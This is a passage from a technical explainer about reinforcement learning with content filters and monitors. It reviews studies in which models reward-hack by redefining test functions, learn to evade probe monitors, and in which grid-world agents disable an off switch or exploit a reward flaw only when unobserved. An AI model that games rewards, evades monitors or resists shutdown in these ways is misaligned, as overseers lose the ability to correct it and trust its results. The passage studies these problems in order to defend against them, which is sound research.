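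They then added a monitor that flagged reward hacks during training. In the *penalty* condition, a flagged answer lost an amount equal to the reward for a correct solution. In the *screening* condition, the trainer left flagged answers out of the update. The monitor was either the true labels, the true labels with random errors that lowered accuracy to 90% or 70%, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity), or another language model acting as a judge. They did three training runs for each combination.

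With the true labels, the final model hacked in about 0% of answers after penalties and 0.9% after screening, even though no successful hack contributed to training in the screening runs. Those runs still contained *attempted* hacks, such as correct solutions that also redefined the test function. The monitor didn't flag these, so training could reinforce them, and related hacks became more common too. A content filter could have the same problem if the policy often writes acceptable answers that resemble violations.

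Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Two of those four screening runs used the language-model judge, which was only about 50% accurate on reward hacks during training.

At similar monitor accuracy, models trained with screening performed 2.3% better at programming than models trained with penalties. *Steering RL Training* attributes the difference to false alarms. GRPO applies a penalty to the whole answer, so penalising a wrongly flagged solution also discourages the sound code in it, whereas screening only leaves that solution out of the update. This could matter a great deal for moderation, because most of the flagged responses in the benchmark by Hu and colleagues were acceptable, and a penalty on every flag would have discouraged them too.

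*Steering RL Training* also describes how each method can fail. In one screening run, the probe came to flag more than half of the answers. This left few answers in each batch, and correct ones were rare, so the hacks the probe missed had a large influence on training. A trainer could reduce this problem by generating extra answers to replace the dropped ones, much as *DAPO* generates answers to extra prompts to fill a batch.

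Penalties failed when they were too small. Suppose a hack earns *g* more than an honest but wrong answer, and the monitor catches it with probability *p*. The hack is worth less than the wrong answer on average only if

$$p\,c > g, \quad \text{or} \quad c > \frac{g}{p}$$

In these experiments, *c* equalled *g*, so hacks kept an advantage over wrong answers whenever the monitor missed some of them. The penalty run in which hacking broke out used the labels with 90% accuracy. To remove this advantage with those labels, *c* would have had to be at least 1.11 times *g*.

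### The 2026 follow-up

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated their comparison on a larger scale in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used the same model and loophole, but trained for 400 steps and ran each setting ten times. They tested a constant penalty, a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, and screening. A correct solution earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned another 0.5.

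They calculate the average reward for hacking under a constant penalty of 3 and a monitor with 90% accuracy. A hack earns 3.5 and loses 2.7 on average, which leaves 0.8. If the model solves 35% of the problems, an honest attempt is worth about 1.25 after an average loss of 0.3 to false alarms. At the model's initial success rate of 20%, the same calculation gives 0.8 for an honest attempt, the same as for a hack. This may help explain why they also found less hacking when the training problems were easier. For a content filter, it suggests that a penalty works best when the policy can already write a good safe answer.

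Hacking did not fall when the penalty was half the usual size or the monitor flagged too little. Giving the monitor more influence over the reward suppressed hacking better but made the model more likely to learn to evade the monitor. With the strongest proportional penalty, the model ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

Wong and colleagues now recommend screening instead of penalties when the monitor is a probe. With screening, the model didn't learn to change its internal activity to avoid detection, although in some runs it still found hacks that the probe missed. Screening brought no benefit when the monitor was a language-model judge. In the earlier result, the probe worked better with penalties, but that probe was trained on examples of the same loophole, whereas the later one was trained on other datasets and was probably easier to evade. The later runs were also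 twice as long, which gave the model more time to find the probe's weaknesses.

Wong and colleagues then tried screening on two other tasks, together with easier training data and a probe set to flag more answers. In the first, a medical chat, the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. A simple probe penalty hadn't reduced this behaviour, but the combined changes cut it by 22.4 percentage points while lowering performance by 1.2 points. In the second, writing biographies, the model earned more reward by inventing facts. The combined changes reduced this problem by only 9 points, and screening made the result slightly worse than a penalty would have. The probe caught only about 30% of the invented material that appeared during training, so screening couldn't remove the rest and the model was still rewarded for it.

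## Rewritten outputs: which text gets the credit

A blocking filter's stock refusal has little value as a training example, but a rewriting filter produces a new answer, often the one the policy should have written. After the reward model scores that answer, the trainer can use the score to make either the raw text or the rewrite more likely.

### The two gradients

Let *y* be the raw text and *z* the text that leaves the filter. If the classifier doesn't flag *y*, then *z* is the same text. If it does, a rewriter produces *z* with probability *q(z | x, y)*. The two possible updates are

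$$g_{\text{raw}} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad g_{\text{rewrite}} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

The two updates use the same samples and scores and differ only in the text inside the logarithm. The first update rewards violations that the rewriter repairs well, so the policy in the four-output example ended up writing caught violations three quarters of the time.

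The second update looks like an ordinary policy gradient for *z*. But the ordinary formula assumes that the policy sampled the text, and here the text comes from the policy and the rewriter together, with probability

$$m(z \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, q(z \mid x, y)$$

Training on text that another process sampled is called *off-policy* learning.

Suppose, for example, that the policy answers one prompt with a violation 60% of the time, a refusal 39% of the time and a good safety warning 1% of the time. The filter rewrites every violation into the same warning. The warning scores 0.7 and a refusal 0.2, so the average score after filtering is 0.505. The next table gives the average push on each output's logit if the trainer subtracts this average from the scores. The last column shows supervised fine-tuning, which ignores the scores and trains the policy to imitate every text the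 filter outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | Raw text credited | Rewrite credited | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 60% | +0.117 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Warning | 1% | +0.002 | +0.119 | +0.60 |
| Refusal | 39% | −0.119 | −0.119 | 0 |

Crediting the raw text pushes the violation up about 60 times as hard as the warning. Crediting the rewrite pushes the warning up but doesn't push the violation down, because the violation never appears among the filtered texts. As refusals become rarer, most of their probability at first goes to the violation, which rises to about 83%. The warning then starts to displace it, but nearly every filtered output is now the same warning with the same score, which leaves little to learn from. When refusals have fallen to 0.6%, the policy still writes the violation 52% of the time, and the push on the warning is about a fortieth of what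 it was. For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, speeds this up, but the probabilities follow the same path.

Supervised fine-tuning moves probability directly from the violation to the warning, which may be one reason methods that train on revised answers often use it. But it also trains the model to imitate any violation the filter misses.

### What importance weights would correct

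The standard correction for off-policy text is an *importance weight*. The trainer multiplies each sample by the probability of the text under the policy, divided by its probability under the process that produced it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim m}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)}{m(z \mid x)}\; r(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\right]$$

The correction gives less weight to texts that the rewriter makes more common, so each text has the influence it would have had if the policy had sampled it. In the example, the warning makes up 61% of the filtered outputs but 1% of the policy's own, so its weight is 1/61. This removes almost all of what the policy would have learned from the rewrites. The correction also can't restore the violation's influence, because no samples of the violation remain to be weighted.

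A developer who uses a rewriter to show the policy good answers it would rarely find may therefore not want the full correction. The correction is also hard to compute, because its denominator is a sum over every raw text that could have led to *z*, and a language model has too many possible outputs to go through. If another company runs the rewriter, the developer may not know *q*. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) describes the same obstacle for recorded conversations, where the policy that produced the data is often unknown.

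A developer who runs the rewriter can avoid the sum by dividing by *q(z | x, y)* for the one raw text that occurred. But the resulting weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each token in the rewrite. If the policy gives each token 0.9 times the probability that the rewriter gave it, the weight of a 300-token rewrite is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A few rewrites to which the policy assigns high probability would then dominate the update.

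*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) analyses this problem for a model that writes a second answer after reading feedback on its first. Training aims to make the model write the better answer on its first attempt. Importance weights would make the update unbiased, but even a moderate difference between first and second answers can produce extreme weights. The paper treats the mild bias from dropping the weights as the smaller problem.

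### What the learner records

The trainer's choice of text also affects whether the policy adapts to the filter. Langlois and Everitt study this with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. To the usual description of a reinforcement learning task, it adds a function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which is the probability that action *a* takes effect in state *s* when the learner's policy is π. If nothing modifies the learner's actions, this equals π(a | s). The function depends on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who checks how the learner would behave elsewhere before letting it act.

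Q-learning is one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which predicts the total future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. After every step it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here *R* is the reward, *s′* the next state, α the step size, and γ a discount on later rewards. In Langlois and Everitt's version, *a* is the executed action, even if the learner chose a different one. The maximum also assumes that the learner can take the best action next. Neither part of the correction depends on *P_A*, and Langlois and Everitt prove that the algorithm learns the values the task would have if no actions were modified.

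The proof requires the learner to experience every action in every state repeatedly. A filter that always blocks a certain action violates this condition, so no evidence of that action's value ever enters the table.

Direct reward maximisation, by contrast, adapts to modifications of the output. An evolution strategy, for example, tries out whole policies and moves towards those that earn more total reward. Modifications change that total, so they affect which policies the search moves towards.

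Langlois and Everitt compared these algorithms in two small grid worlds. In Off-Switch, the agent has to reach a goal, but a supervisor may permanently stop it halfway there. The agent can prevent this by pressing a button that disables the off switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky lies on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards random actions replace 90% of the agent's choices. They included two versions of Sarsa, an algorithm that resembles Q-learning but bases its estimates on a particular next action instead of the best one. The "virtual" version uses the next action that the policy would choose, and the "empirical" version uses the one that takes effect.

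| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

None of the four behaves well in both worlds. Q-learning doesn't take the interruptions into account, so it leaves the off switch alone but also drinks the whisky.

Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can reverse Q-learning's behaviour by recording the action before the modification. If the drunk agent chose "right" but stumbled left, the table would credit "right" with the result of going left. Every choice after drinking the whisky would then get a low value, and the agent would learn to avoid the whisky. This works only when the modification depends on the policy's behaviour in the current state.

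In a third test, ignoring the supervisor was the safer behaviour. The agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and in both it earned more reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. Before a real attempt, the supervisor simulated the policy and aborted the attempt if it exploited the flaw. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, and the supervisor caught it every time. The evolution strategy found a policy that avoided the flaw in simulation and exploited it in reality. This policy earned the most reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable because its behaviour makes the faulty reward obvious.

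Crediting a language model's raw text corresponds to recording the action before modification, so the policy adapts to the filter. Crediting the rewrite corresponds to recording the executed action. Q-learning ignores the filter in that case, but a policy trained with GRPO or PPO may not, because these are policy-gradient methods and have no table of action values.

Langlois and Everitt include one test of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. The learner chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the modification favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning did not account for the modification, always chose the first action and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to choose mostly the worst action, which made the modification favour the other two, and earned 0.55. REINFORCE chose the first two actions about equally often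 and earned −0.54, the lowest result. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise explanation to future work, but one relevant difference is that Q-learning estimates each action's value separately, however often the action occurs, whereas a policy gradient also gives more weight to actions that the modification makes common. This biased update can produce a policy that suits neither the filtered task nor the unfiltered one.

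### Training on revised answers

An early language-model method avoided the problem by using supervised learning on the model's revised answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised its answer according to a written principle, such as one against illegal or unethical content, and then revised the answer. It did this four times per prompt, each time with a principle picked at random from 16.

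The researchers then paired each revision with the original prompt and left out the first answer and the critique. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on revisions for 182,831 such prompts and ordinary helpful answers to 135,296 others. The model therefore learned to write the corrected text directly from the prompt.

The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions raised harmlessness scores further but lowered scores for pure helpfulness. In human comparisons, the fine-tuned model was less harmful than the model trained only for helpfulness, but more harmful and less helpful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human judgements of both qualities.

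Bai and colleagues then trained this model with reinforcement learning, scoring the policy's own answers, which made it much less harmful. The revisions had already made good answers common enough for the policy to find, so this second stage needed less exploration. This order keeps the off-policy text out of the policy gradient. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) similarly trains language-model agents by supervised fine-tuning on actions that the model has improved after reading a critique.

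A single reinforcement learning update can also include both raw and revised text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics and science questions in *Critique-GRPO*. When every answer in a group is wrong, another model criticises the answers and the policy tries again. The trainer adds some of the new attempts to the group, choosing correct ones first, and treats them as answers to the original question.

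The method replaces the importance weight with a ratio that gives *more* influence to tokens that the policy assigns low probability, which is almost the opposite of the standard correction. This ratio accounted for most of the improvement from using revisions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 42.7% without revisions to 43.3% with one randomly chosen revision per group, 44.0% with better-chosen revisions, and 47.1% when the new ratio was added. Running ordinary GRPO first and then fine-tuning on revisions reached only 43.2%, but that comparison used GRPO with a KL penalty.

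The method drops the KL penalty so that the policy can move far enough to learn the unfamiliar text. It also limits the number of revisions per group because too many made the policy's choices much more random and lowered its performance. Revisions from another model can help too. A stronger model trained with revisions from a weaker one, which had access to the correct final answers, reached 65.6%, compared with 63.8% for GRPO alone. This setup is closer to using an external rewriter, but a program can check whether a mathematical revision is correct, while a safety rewriter's mistakes are harder to detect.

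A low-scoring rewrite also risks destabilising training, since the policy may have been very unlikely to write it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that answers with negative advantages can cause similar instability if the policy has changed a lot since it sampled them. DeepSeek leaves such answers out of the update but keeps those with positive advantages.

### WaltzRL: both answers in their own context

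WaltzRL avoids the off-policy problem by having the policy write its own revisions and crediting each text in the context where the policy wrote it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University introduced it in *The Alignment Waltz* (2025). The system has two language models, a *conversation agent* that answers the user and a *feedback agent* that reviews the answer.

The feedback agent labels each answer as unsafe, as an unnecessary refusal, or as neither. If it finds a problem, it writes advice, and the conversation agent answers again with the advice in its context. The experiments allowed one revision. The system therefore works like a rewriting filter, except that it also corrects unnecessary refusals.

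The conversation agent's reward is the same for first and revised answers:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is neither unsafe nor an unnecessary refusal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The feedback agent earns a reward for the improvement it causes. If *c₀* is the first answer and *c₁* the revision, its reward is

$$R_f = \alpha\,\big[R_c(c_1) - R_c(c_0)\big]\,R_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, R_{\text{label}} + \gamma\, R_{\text{format}}$$

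R_label is 1 if both labels are correct and 0 otherwise, and R_format is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. The weights α, λ and γ are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1. With correct labels, the feedback agent earns the full 1.0 for turning an unsafe answer into a good one, but only 0.35 if the revision is still unsafe.

In the first stage of training, only the feedback agent learns. In the second, both agents learn, and λ is set to zero because most first answers are acceptable by then and the agent could overfit to that label.

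For each conversation, the trainer updates the conversation agent on one of two examples chosen at random. The first pairs the user's prompt with the initial answer. The second pairs the whole exchange, including the advice, with the revised answer, so the trainer never treats the revision as a direct reply to the prompt. The conversation agent sampled each answer in the context it is paired with, so the usual probability ratio is correct. The initial answer receives its own reward and gets no credit for a good revision, so the policy has no incentive to write violations that the feedback agent will fix.

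Zhang and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in both roles. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers on three sets of adversarial prompts and the average share of refusals on two sets of harmless ones.

| System | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a blocking filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without feedback | 12.2% | 8.6% |
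| Reinforcement learning, then a blocking filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Both agents, untrained | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

On WildJailbreak, one of the adversarial sets, WaltzRL cut unsafe answers from 39.0% to 4.6%, and on the harder set of harmless prompts it cut refusals from 45.3% to 9.9%. The most informative comparison is with the fourth row, where a model trained with the same reward runs behind Meta's Llama Guard 4. This blocking filter made the trained model safer but raised its over-refusal from 8.6% to 14.9%, an increase that WaltzRL avoided by revising answers instead of blocking them.

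The content of the advice also mattered. In another test, the untrained conversation agent received a fixed sentence, based on the true labels, that told it either to avoid unsafe content or to stop refusing. Unsafe answers fell to 7.0%, but over-refusal fell only to 16.6%. When a model treats a request as risky, the advice apparently has to include a reason to answer it.

Training both agents together worked better than training only the feedback agent, which left 5.1% unsafe answers and 14.2% over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues updated the conversation agent on initial answers alone, the rates were 3.7% and 8.6%, nearly as good as with both initial and revised answers. Using revised answers alone gave 5.8% and 9.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from scoring the conversation agent's initial answers, and learning to use feedback added a little.

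The results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The same classifier, WildGuard, supplied the training labels and judged the final answers, so the agents could have learned to exploit its mistakes. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the system. At the end of training, revised answers still received clearly higher rewards than initial ones, so the system still needs its feedback agent. On ordinary requests, though, the trained feedback agent stepped in only 6.7% of the time, down from 42.6% before training.

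### Filters that act on each token

A filter can also act while the policy is writing. Before the policy picks each token, the filter can replace the logits of forbidden tokens with a very large negative number, which reduces their probability to almost zero. This is *action masking*, which Krasowski and colleagues list alongside replacement and projection.

The output is then the masked policy's own sample, so there is no separate rewrite to credit. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove that the resulting update is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy, as long as the trainer applies the mask when computing the probabilities.

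Their example has four actions with equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the learner picks the first and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the update to the four logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If a mask forbids the third action, the other three each have a probability of one third, and the update becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The forbidden action's logit doesn't change, so training never teaches the policy to avoid that action. Similarly, if a flagged output is dropped, the policy gets no update from it.

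Huang and Ontañón measured the consequences in a simple strategy game, in which an agent commands units to harvest resources. The mask kept the agent from selecting squares without a unit it could command. On the largest map, usually only two of the 576 squares held such a unit. After training with the mask, some agents kept it and others played without it. A third group trained without a mask and received penalties for invalid actions. The table shows the average reward per game over four training runs, using the smallest penalty they tried for the third group.

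| Map size | Mask kept | Mask removed after training | Penalty of 0.01 instead of a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 0.5 |

Without the mask, the agents lost more than half of their reward on the two largest maps. On the 16 × 16 map, they selected an invalid square about 165 times per game, out of at most 200 actions. On every map but the smallest, they still did far better than the agents trained with penalties, which sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. That part of the result probably has little relevance to language models, since a pretrained model already writes acceptable text most of the time and so has rewards to learn from.

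Huang and Ontañón also tested what they call naive masking, in which the agent samples its actions with the mask but the trainer computes the update with the unmasked probabilities. These agents earned similar rewards, but their policy changed much more between updates. On the largest map, they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% when the trainer used the mask in both places.

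Masks work well for rules that can be checked at each step, such as a list of banned words or a required format. Whether content is harmful usually depends on a longer passage. Suppose the policy starts an answer with "Mix" 90% of the time and "Never" 10% of the time, and nearly every answer that starts with "Mix" becomes a violation several words later. A mask that takes effect only at that point leaves "Mix" in place and forces an awkward ending. Generating whole answers until one passes would produce answers that mostly start with "Never". Training with the mask could reduce the problem, because the awkward endings would score badly and the policy would learn to start differently.

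Masking during language-model training has mostly been used to exclude very unlikely tokens. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) introduced an algorithm that restricts the policy to the tokens that are most probable under a periodically updated copy of it. Many systems now use *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 90%.

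Naive masking creates a mismatch between sampling and training. Say a token has a probability of 0.45 and the tokens left after masking have a total probability of 0.9. The system then samples the token with a probability of 0.5. If the trainer computes the current policy's probability without the mask, the ratio between new and old is 0.9, although the policy hasn't changed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that this violates the assumptions behind importance sampling and destabilises training. DeepSeek therefore stores the mask for every token during sampling and applies it again when computing the current policy's probabilities, so both probabilities cover the same set of tokens. DeepSeek found that sampling with a mask and reusing it in training helped the model keep to one language during training.

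A content filter could cause a much larger mismatch. If it forbids tokens that hold 90% of the probability, the ratio for the remaining ones starts at 0.1. PPO and GRPO limit the effect of ratios outside a range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. When an answer has a negative advantage, any token whose ratio is below that range gets no update from the reward. The policy would then learn nothing from its bad answers at the points where the filter had removed the most probability.

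## The classifier's score as a reward term: crowding at the threshold and over-refusal

A developer can also leave the text unfiltered during training and include the classifier's judgement of the raw output in the reward. One way is to add a fixed reward for every output that the classifier doesn't flag. Another is to subtract the harm score *t* itself. The two methods lead to different behaviour.

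### How outputs crowd at the threshold

Suppose the policy has three possible answers to a prompt: an obvious violation (harm score 0.95), a borderline answer (0.45) and a clearly safe answer (0.05). The filter's threshold is 0.5. The table applies the optimal-policy formula from the worked example, with β = 0.2 and no reward except the classifier's. In the last row, the reward increases with distance from 0.5, which is the idea behind a method by Ball and Haupt described below.

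| Reward | Violation | Borderline | Clearly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 if not flagged, otherwise 0 | 1.0% | 74.2% | 24.7% |
| Minus the harm score | 4.5% | 27.6% | 67.9% |
| Distance of the harm score from 0.5 | 81.0% | 5.5% | 13.5% |

Rewarding unflagged outputs almost eliminates the violation, but most of the violation's probability moves to the borderline answer. The two unflagged answers earn the same reward, so their probabilities keep their starting ratio of 3 to 1. Once an output is below the threshold, making it safer earns no extra reward. Subtracting the harm score from the reward avoids this, because a lower score always earns more.

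A helpfulness reward can make the crowding worse. If the reward model scores the borderline answer 0.3 higher than the safe one, perhaps because it is more detailed, the ratio under the "not flagged" reward rises from 3:1 to about 13:1.

Theorists have found similar behaviour in *strategic classification*, the study of people who adapt in order to pass a classifier. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), agents pile up exactly at the threshold. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), an agent that faces a low threshold makes only a limited real improvement and closes the remaining gap by gaming the classifier, which is easier. Neither paper deals with language models, but the KL penalty discourages large departures from the starting model much as the cost of adapting discourages large changes by the agents.

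Ball and Haupt warn about this kind of crowding in language models, but their experiments don't measure it directly because none of them includes a model trained only on a "not flagged" reward.

One precaution is to train with a stricter threshold than the deployed filter uses. If training rewards only outputs that score below 0.3 and the filter blocks at 0.5, outputs that crowd just below 0.3 still have some margin.

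### Why the threshold is the worst place to be

Ball and Haupt support their argument with a simple model of what an output is worth to users and society together. Here *t* is the probability that the output is unsafe. If the filter passes the output, the user gains *u*, and society loses 1 if the output is unsafe. If the filter blocks a safe output, the user loses λ. Blocking an unsafe output has a value of zero. The expected utility is therefore

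$$U(t) = \begin{cases} u - t & t < \tau \\ -\lambda(1-t) & t \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

To study the effect of *t* alone, Ball and Haupt hold *u* constant. Below the threshold, utility then falls as *t* rises, because a violation becomes more likely. Above it, utility rises with *t*, because the filter is less likely to be blocking something harmless. The best threshold is the point where passing and blocking are equally good:

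$$u - \tau^* = -\lambda(1-\tau^*) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau^* = \frac{u+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With this threshold, the graph of utility is a V with its lowest point at τ\*. For example, if *u* is 0.2 and λ is 1, the best threshold is 0.6. An output that is certainly safe has a utility of 0.2, one that is certainly unsafe has a utility of 0, and one at the threshold has a utility of −0.4. If the developer chooses a different threshold, utility jumps at that threshold, but the lowest values are still next to it.

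The result only requires that a higher score *t* always means a higher chance that the text is unsafe, so *t* doesn't have to be an exact probability. The score meets this requirement if it has a *monotone likelihood ratio*. Ball and Haupt warn that there is no reason to expect their method to work if the score is far from having this property.

The assumption that *u* is constant is harder to accept. More detail often makes an answer about chemistry or computer security both more useful and riskier. If *u* rises faster than *t*, the most valuable answers that pass are those just below the threshold, and steering the policy away from them makes the system worse.

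Real classifiers also make confident mistakes. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine *guard models*, language models trained as moderation classifiers, and compared each guard's confidence with how often it was right. Several guards made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. For Meta's Llama Guard 2, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 23.2 percentage points over four sets of responses. In another test, the gap ranged from 5.8 to 39.4 points depending on which language model had written the responses. A guard's scores may therefore become less reliable as training changes the policy's writing.

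Newer guards can have the same weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts wrong predictions made with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate classifiers in the comparison, had a substantially higher rate of these errors than the paper's own guard. Moving outputs away from the threshold does not prevent such errors and could make them more common.

Some guards rarely produce intermediate scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were practically zero or one. With that guard, subtracting the score from the reward is almost the same as rewarding all unflagged outputs equally. The score's distance from 0.5 would be about the same for nearly every output, so the policy would learn very little from it.

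### Boundary Guidance

Ball and Haupt's method, *Boundary Guidance*, rewards the policy for outputs that the classifier can judge with confidence:

$$R(x,y) = u(x,y) + |t(x,y) - 0.5|$$

The first term is a reward model's score for helpfulness. The second is largest when the classifier rates the output as almost certainly safe or almost certainly unsafe.

The trained models were three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion. Llama Guard 2 supplied *t*. The 7,880 training prompts were 4,000 jailbreaks, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. Training used GRPO with a KL penalty for one pass through the data, with eight answers per prompt of at most 96 tokens each.

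Ball and Haupt tested every model behind the filter on 1,000 new prompts, divided equally among the three types. GPT-4.1 graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and for harmfulness from 0 to 3. The averages below weight each type of prompt by its share of the training data. In each cell, the first number is helpfulness and the second is harmfulness.

| Model | Before training | Both terms | Classifier term only | Reward model only |
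|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.38 / 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.76 / 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.65 / 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.79 / 0.05 |

Boundary Guidance made all four systems less harmful. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harmfulness score fell from 0.19 to 0.04, with almost no change in helpfulness.

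The last column makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the classifier term, though. Training Qwen2.5-7B on the reward model alone lowered harmfulness to 0.03, and the other two Qwen models also got most or all of their improvement without the classifier. Only Gemma clearly benefited from it. The reward model probably already preferred safe answers to many of these prompts.

The scale of the two terms may also matter. The classifier term can vary by at most 0.5, and Ball and Haupt didn't rescale the reward model's scores. If those scores differ by several points within a group of answers, they almost entirely determine the advantages. Doubling the classifier term's relative weight for Qwen2.5-7B made hardly any difference.

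The averages combine different results for different types of prompt. On ordinary instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness rose slightly, from 3.55 to 3.61. On harmful questions, its harmfulness fell from 0.42 to 0.09, but its helpfulness also fell, from 2.87 to 2.69. Ball and Haupt conclude that the method's success depends on a developer's mix of prompts.

With the classifier term alone, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on ordinary instructions fell from 3.14 to 1.24, close to the lowest possible score. Refusing is an easy way to get the maximum reward because the classifier rates a refusal as safe with high confidence, whatever the prompt. Ball and Haupt suggest that the model was too small to optimise the reward in a better way. Adding the reward model kept helpfulness on ordinary instructions at 2.96.

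Weaker classifiers caused a milder version of the problem in Qwen2.5-7B. With the classifier term alone, helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with ShieldGemma-2B as the classifier, and from 3.02 to 2.71 with a 125-million-parameter guard.

Two other checks weaken the results for the classifier term alone. When Ball and Haupt replaced GRPO with PPO for Qwen2.5-7B, neither score changed significantly. When they used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4.1 to grade the answers, the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models became less helpful by 0.24 and 0.20 points, although harmfulness still fell. Every result also comes from a single training run, so some differences between the columns may be due to chance.

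### Clearly unsafe text and the missing filter

Scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so a blatant violation gets as much reward from the classifier term as a perfectly safe answer. In the table of three answers, this raised the violation's probability from 60% to 81%. The filter would block it every time, but without the filter about four in five users would receive it.

Boundary Guidance gives every output its helpfulness score, blocked or not. In the utility model, a blocked output earns no *u*, because the user never sees it. Suppose a reward model that ignores the content policy gives all three answers 0.8. Under Boundary Guidance, the violating answer still ends at 81%. If only the two unflagged answers received the 0.8, as in the utility model, it would fall to about 7%.

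Ball and Haupt's evaluation can't detect this problem because the judge grades the filtered output, and a blocked answer counts as completely harmless. If training turns a borderline answer that used to pass the filter into an obvious violation that gets blocked, measured harmfulness falls even though the policy's own text has become worse. The falling scores could therefore mean that the policy is safer, that its violations are easier to block, or both.

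Another of their experiments shows that a policy can learn to write more blatant text. They used a second classifier to judge the prompt, giving it a score *t_p*, and changed the reward to

$$R''(x,y) = \mathrm{sgn}\big(t_p(x) - 0.5\big)\,\big(t(x,y) - 0.5\big)$$

For prompts that the second classifier considers safe, this rewards safe answers. For unsafe prompts, it rewards answers with *high* harm scores, in the hope that the filter will catch them more easily.

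The number of test answers the filter blocked rose from 88 to 360 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 33 to 305 for Qwen2.5-14B. But the answers that reached users also became more harmful, with scores rising from 0.19 to 0.29 for the 7B model and from 0.14 to 0.27 for the 14B model. The models refused less often and wrote more explicit violations, some of which the filter missed. One answer that got through offered tips for cheating on a maths exam.

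Boundary Guidance rewards violations less directly. It pushes flagged text towards higher harm scores and unflagged text towards lower ones, so its effect depends heavily on what the policy writes at the start of training. The effect is probably mild if the model already refuses most harmful requests, but if the model is weakly trained, removing the filter could expose many more serious violations than before.

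Replacing the filter might also cause trouble, because text that one classifier confidently rejects may pass another. Ball and Haupt leave this case to future work. A developer who may later change or remove the filter would do better to subtract the harm score from the reward, which never rewards an answer for being more harmful.

### When the guard is the only reward

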